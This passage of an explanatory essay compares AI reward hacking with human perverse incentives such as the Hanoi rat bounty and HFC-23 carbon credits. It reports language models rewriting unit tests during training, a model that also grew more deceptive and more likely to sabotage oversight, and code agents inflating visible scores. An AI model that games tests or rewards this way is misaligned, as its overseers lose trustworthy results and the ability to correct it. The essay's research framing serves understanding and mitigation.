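The post's author also raises the main objection to the idea. Training usually rewards only the last response in a conversation, so a model may learn to correct mistakes it finds but isn't rewarded for having made them. The author suggests that the habit of making mistakes could still spread. Suppose developers train a model on conversations written by an earlier version that tends to make small mistakes and correct any it sees. Those conversations contain more mistakes to correct, so the next round of training favors the habit, even though no single response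 is rewarded for a mistake. The author calls the idea a hypothesis and reports no experiment.

### Finding the loop

To learn to make messes, a system has to try making one and then clean it up. A robot that never spills anything during training gets no evidence that spilling leads to reward. Training must also credit some of the reward for cleaning to the earlier act of making the mess. This doesn't happen if the robot is trained only on immediate reward, even if it often spills things by accident.

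A system can also try a hack, fail at it, and return to it later. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave language models a reward of 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing every test. The models could edit the function that ran the tests, though nobody told them to. From the first training step, they tried to rewrite the tests in many of their attempts, but most of these failed because the models wrote new tests that their own code couldn't pass. They then turned to solving the problems properly. When that brought too little reward, they began rewriting the tests again at about step 25, in a different way that worked.

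A system like the cleaning robot may not have to discover the trick by chance. A language model's training text includes a great deal about tests, cheating and perverse rewards, so the model can propose a hack before training has rewarded one. A designer can more easily control the second requirement, that the earlier step of making the mess gets credit for the later reward.

In 2025, Farquhar and co-authors introduced MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method that stops later rewards from strengthening an earlier action. MONA rewards each action for its immediate result and adds an overseer's score for how useful the action looks for the future.

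In one experiment with the training method MONA, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning reward if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass, but with MONA it didn't. In another experiment, an agent in a small grid world pushed boxes into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected the first box going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in more boxes, but with MONA it pushed in one box, as intended.

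MONA would train the cleaning robot to judge dumping by its immediate penalty of 0.1 and the overseer's approval, without counting the 0.9 for cleaning at the next step. The robot would dump only if the overseer approved of dumping, which a sensible person wouldn't. However, the robot also couldn't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer didn't see the value of its steps. MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that increase reward in a single step, such as pouring away bleach when the reward is based on how much bleach is used.

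### Does a trained system pursue reward?

Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, that people often infer a trained system's goals too quickly from what its reward function favours. In Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it during training, so the resulting system need not have reward as its goal, or any concept of reward at all. A robot trained only on other people's messes could learn to find dirt and remove it. If somebody later gave it an arm that could tip over bins, it might go on cleaning as before, even though tipping them over would now earn more reward.

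This is a fair warning about the calculation for the two-state room, which shows which policy earns the most reward, not which one training will produce. The Stanford controller is a small example of the difference, since it failed to collect even the easy reward for stopping.

Training still produces reward hacks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examines a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to hack the unit tests for its programming tasks during reinforcement learning. As training went on, the model also became more deceptive about its use of tools and more likely to sabotage oversight, while both tendencies declined in a comparison model that did not hack.

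Turner's argument is consistent with much of this. Those models received reward for hacking, so training strengthened hacking, and this doesn't require a desire for reward. But that is limited comfort to a designer worried about spills. If the robot spills something once during training and earns reward for cleaning it up, ordinary reinforcement learning can strengthen the whole sequence, whatever the robot wants. Turner's argument is more reassuring about a loop that the system never tried in training.

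Reward hacking in general is now common enough to measure. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* followed thousands of runs in which agents built on three frontier models repeatedly revised code to improve its score on a visible set of evaluations. The researchers kept a second set hidden from the agents. The visible score improved without any gain on the hidden evaluations in 73.8% of the runs on Kernel-Bench, which concerns code for graphics processors, and in 46.8% of the runs on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems.

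As optimisation increased from 10 to 100 steps, the share of reward hacking rose from 26.4% to 57.8%. Asking the agents to criticise their own work cut hacking on Kernel-Bench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it brought no consistent improvement on ALE-Bench and sometimes increased hacking.

These figures include every improvement that fails to carry over to the hidden evaluations, even when the code just happens to fit the visible ones too closely, so they don't show how often an agent creates a problem in order to solve it. An agent could gain by damaging the program first if it were rewarded for each improvement along the way, as with the Stanford bonus for fixing broken tests, but not if its score depended only on the final program.

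## Bounties and carbon credits that paid people to make the problem

People have also earned money for each unit of something harmful they removed, and some responded by producing more. Economists call such a payment a perverse incentive because it encourages the outcome it was meant to prevent. The most famous example, from colonial India, may never have happened. The best documented one involves a waste gas from refrigerant factories.

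### Cobras in Delhi

In the usual story, British officials in Delhi offered a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. When the officials found out and stopped paying, the breeders released their worthless snakes, leaving Delhi with more cobras than before. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) says the German economist Horst Siebert named this pattern the "cobra effect" in a 2001 book of the same name.

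The cobra story lacks details that anyone could check. In a 2012 episode of the radio show Freakonomics, the finance professor Vikas Mehrotra credits the bounty to "the British governor, or whoever", and gives no date, price or number of snakes. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) calls the story apocryphal and finds little historical evidence for it, and Le Breton agrees. The trivia site FunFactz reports that a snake society searched in 2025 for records of cobra breeding and found none from the period, but this is weak evidence for either side.

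Whether or not the story is true, its ending applies to the robot. If the designer withdrew the per-mess reward just after the robot had dumped dirt, the robot would have no reason to clean it up.

### Rats in Hanoi

A similar scheme did exist in Hanoi. The historian Michael G. Vann came across it in the French colonial archives (Gilbert, 2018, *Interview with Michael G. Vann*). A file on the destruction of animals held about 100 sheets listing the rats killed in the city each day in the spring and summer of 1902. The French had built modern sewers, rats had moved in, and officials feared that the rats would spread bubonic plague. The officials offered a bounty on rats but didn't want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they paid about a penny for each tail.

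The daily count of rats killed began at about 500. It reached 7,442 on 19 May and 20,114 on 12 June, then fell to nothing in July. These figures don't show how many rats came from farms, and Vann's interviews differ on who killed them. On Freakonomics, Vann attributes the counts to hired exterminators and says the bounty came later. In Franceschini's interview with him, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, the bounty starts in April and seems to account for hundreds of thousands of kills.

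Officials found evidence of breeding after about three months. Live rats without tails were running around outside Hanoi, villagers in the suburbs had set up rat farms, and smugglers were bringing in rats from all over Tonkin, the northern part of Vietnam.

Cutting the tail off a live rat fakes the evidence of a kill. The official pays for a rat that is still alive, much as a designer might reward a robot for a clean room when it has only closed its eyes. Paying for whole carcasses would have stopped this trick, but not the farms. A farmer could deliver carcasses instead of tails, and the rats would really be dead, just as the mess-making robot really does clean up each mess. The smugglers did what the agent in Russell and Norvig's 1995 footnote does when it brings in a load of dirt every morning.

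The villagers faked kills by cutting off rats' tails for the bounty, then released the rats to breed. Raising rats must have been cheap, since a penny a tail made it worthwhile. Vann told Franceschini that the French eventually found it more effective to quarantine the sick, burn their belongings and seize corpses, although these measures angered the residents.

But a growing pest population doesn't prove that anyone is breeding the pest. In 2007 Fort Benning, a US Army base in Georgia, began paying hunters $40 for each wild pig's tail. Rob Holtfreter, a wildlife researcher, estimated the starting population at about 1,000 pigs. Hunters reported killing more than that in a year and a half, yet Holtfreter found that the population had grown. Local butchers told Freakonomics that people had tried to buy tails from them or from pig farms, where a piglet cost $5 or $10. Handing in these tails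 would have cheated the army without adding any wild pigs. Freakonomics attributes the growth to the end of a drought and to the canteen leftovers that the base gave hunters as bait. The army ended the bounty after three years, having spent about $125,000.

### A waste gas worth more than the product

Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. They can burn it, but without a payment or a regulation they usually release it. The Kyoto Protocol, the UN climate agreement of 1997, set up the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), which let factories in developing countries earn credits for burning the gas. Each credit represented one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in another gas, kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and companies in richer countries bought the credits to cover their own emissions.

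Burning one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, according to *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016). An incinerator cost about $13.6 million to install. *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* (Carbon Market Watch, 2010), a request to tighten the crediting rule, put the running cost at about 8 cents per credit and considered credit prices of $10 to $30. At those prices, a factory that already had an incinerator spent less than $1,000 to burn a tonne of HFC-23 and received at least $117,000 in credits.

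Making more HFC-23 was also cheap. Factories typically produce 1.5 to 4 tonnes of it for every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22, and operators can lower this ratio by adjusting the process. An operator who wanted more HFC-23 could leave the process unadjusted and lose a little HCFC-22, or make more HCFC-22.

At a waste ratio of 3%, making a tonne of HCFC-22 produced enough waste to earn 351 credits, worth $3,510 at $10 each. In 2008, the price of HCFC-22 in China fell to 8,000 yuan a tonne, a little under $1,200 at the time. After China's 65% tax on credit revenue, a factory kept about $1,230 per tonne, roughly what it got for the HCFC-22 itself. Carbon Market Watch warned that a factory could make HCFC-22, release it into the air instead of selling it, and still profit.

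### The baseline

The regulators had foreseen part of this problem and limited each factory's credits with a baseline, the amount of HFC-23 they assumed it would release each year without the scheme. For most factories, the baseline was the highest annual output of HCFC-22 in a reference period that ended in 2004, multiplied by the lowest waste ratio from that period or 3%, whichever was lower. Factories that had operated for less than three years in that period couldn't join, so nobody could build a new one to earn credits.

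Suppose the limits for one factory are 20,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 and a waste ratio of 2.5%. Running at both limits, it burns 500 tonnes of HFC-23 a year and earns 5.85 million credits. If the operator improves the process to lower the ratio to 1.5%, the factory earns only 3.51 million credits, a loss of $23.4 million at $10 per credit. Letting the ratio rise above 2.5% earns nothing extra. The operator does best by keeping waste at the limit, just as the robot would make three messes a day if its designer capped its reward at three.

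Operators could also raise the baseline in advance. The scheme became public in 2003, but the reference period ran through 2004, so they had time to produce more waste before regulators fixed the limits. Munnings and colleagues cite evidence from Michael Wara, an environmental-law researcher, that factories did this. Increasing output was the surer method. The rule used the highest output but the lowest waste ratio, so one unusually dirty year would not have raised the limit on waste.

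### What the factories did

Using data from registered projects, Schneider (2011) found in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't earn credits for it. Their total output of HCFC-22 seemed to depend mainly on the scheme's rules.

The 2010 request from Carbon Market Watch shows the same pattern factory by factory, using 163 monitoring reports from a scheme with 19 registered projects. Before the scheme, waste ratios ranged from 1.64% to 5.44% and often varied from year to year. Once credits were available, 11 factories held their ratios at or just above their own limits. Another began below its limit, then stayed above it in every later report, perhaps because its operators realised how much money they were losing.

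Two factories used up their yearly allowance early and then couldn't earn credits for an entire monitoring period. Both ran at much lower waste ratios then, and one got down to 1.1%. Two periods are a small sample, but each factory is compared with itself, so differences in equipment between factories can't explain the lower ratios. Another factory made 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its limit, then cut back or shut down, and started again on the first day of the next crediting year.

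Russia provided a further test, because some factories there dropped their limits partway through. They earned credits under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's scheme for countries with emissions targets. In 2015 Schneider and Kollmuss studied four Russian plants that produced HFC-23 or waste sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), an even more powerful greenhouse gas. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) summarises the results. In June 2011 two projects adopted new monitoring plans that removed the limits, backdated to January 2010. Credits were then selling for more than €10.

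In the second quarter of 2011, waste rose abruptly to levels far above past or projected amounts, and it stayed high. Most of the increase came from more waste per unit of product, and little came from extra production. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the four plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66% to 79% of the credits issued for periods without limits. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 at one plant rose from 2% of useful output to 16.9%.

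Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that operators made more waste to earn more credits. Their paper also describes monitoring reports that listed more HFC-23 burned than produced, and two projects that claimed to prevent 93 to 199 tonnes of SF6 emissions a year, although Russia had earlier reported emitting only 28 to 53 tonnes a year. Some of the extra waste may therefore have existed only on paper, making it more like the tails of live rats than like farmed rats. Errors in Russia's national figures could also explain part of the gap.

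### Did the credits raise emissions?

If a factory makes extra HFC-23 and burns all of it, the gas itself does almost no harm to the climate. *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015) explains that the harm comes from selling the credit. The buyer can release another tonne of carbon dioxide even though nobody has cut emissions by a tonne. The robot's reward has no such effect, because nobody can trade it for permission to make another mess.

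It is less clear that the CDM raised emissions overall. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 factories, 11 in China and one in Mexico, and compared the factories' baselines with three forecasts of what the factories would have released without the scheme. They found that factories probably received too many credits for some of their waste but burned almost as much other waste without earning any credits. This happened because HCFC-22 production grew in the forecasts, while the baselines stayed fixed.

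The result depends heavily on those forecasts, which range from 84,000 to 145,000 tonnes of HFC-23 released by factories in developing countries from 2002 to 2013. The result is also compatible with Schneider's finding, since a factory can run a wasteful process to reach its limit and still burn some gas without earning anything for it.

### Ending the payments

Carbon Market Watch proposed crediting factories for burning HFC-23 waste only up to 0.2% of their HCFC-22 output, far below the ratio any factory had achieved. Factories would gain nothing by raising their waste ratio, but they would still have a reason to burn all their waste, because releasing any would reduce their credits. For a given HCFC-22 output, credits would depend on how little HFC-23 escaped, much as the clean-room reward depends on the state of the room. A later version of the CDM rule set the default ratio at 1%, just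 below the 1.1% that one factory had reached when it couldn't earn credits.

Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, doubted that a stricter baseline would solve the problem, and showed why with a simple game. A factory owner decides whether to start production, and then the regulator decides whether to grant credits. If the regulator refuses, the owner releases the gas, because burning it costs money. So once production has started, the regulator does better by granting the credits. The owner knows this and ignores any threat to withhold them. Calel suggested finding a way for the regulator to commit to refusing credits, or paying for the destruction of the gas directly through an international fund. The robot's designer can commit more easily, since the reward function applies whatever rule the designer wrote.

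Some buyers instead stopped accepting HFC-23 credits. New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using them from December 2012, and the European Union did the same after April 2013. The problem in Calel's game remained, because the factories still produced the gas and could release it once the payments stopped, as the breeders in the Delhi story released their cobras. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the CDM factories would release the equivalent of about 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they left the scheme after their first crediting period.

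### How people differ from the robot

The closest human match to the robot is a small child, the daughter of Tom Griffiths. In *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian, who writes books about computer science, says that his friend Griffiths praised her for sweeping up some rubbish with a toy brush and pan. She then tipped the rubbish back onto the floor and swept it up again. Christian concludes that Griffiths should have praised the clean floor. The girl did exactly what the agent does in the later edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, though the anecdote is second-hand and she may just have enjoyed sweeping.

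The girl, the rat farmers, the factories and the robot can all gain from making a mess, for the same reason. People don't always do it, because they usually know what the payment is for, but the robot has only its reward to guide it. Near Fort Benning, the butcher Jason Daffin disapproved of selling spare tails to hunters because "right's right and wrong's wrong". Two of the CDM factories spent several years making less HCFC-22 than they could have earned credits for, and Carbon Market Watch suggests that their operators may not have wanted to exploit the scheme.

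Knowing the purpose of a rule can also make it easier to exploit. A factory manager can read the crediting rule and work out that lowering the waste ratio would lose money, whereas the robot has to try it first.

Governments can punish people for fraud, but this works better against faking results than against creating more of the problem. Someone who hands in the tail of a live rat is lying about having killed it, but a factory that runs a wasteful process and burns the waste can report everything accurately and stay within the rules. Penalties can also be harder to apply to people than to robots. Christian points out that an employer can't simply take back someone's salary for a mistake, whereas a designer can subtract reward every time the robot makes a mess.

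A bounty can also attract people who had nothing to do with the problem before. The economist Steve Levitt told Freakonomics that he probably wouldn't have thought of breeding rats, but hoped he would have been quick to copy a neighbour who did. The CDM prevented this by excluding new factories, so only existing ones could make extra waste. The robot in the two-state room can make at most one mess every two steps, but a bounty on rats can keep attracting new breeders until the people paying it notice or run out of money.
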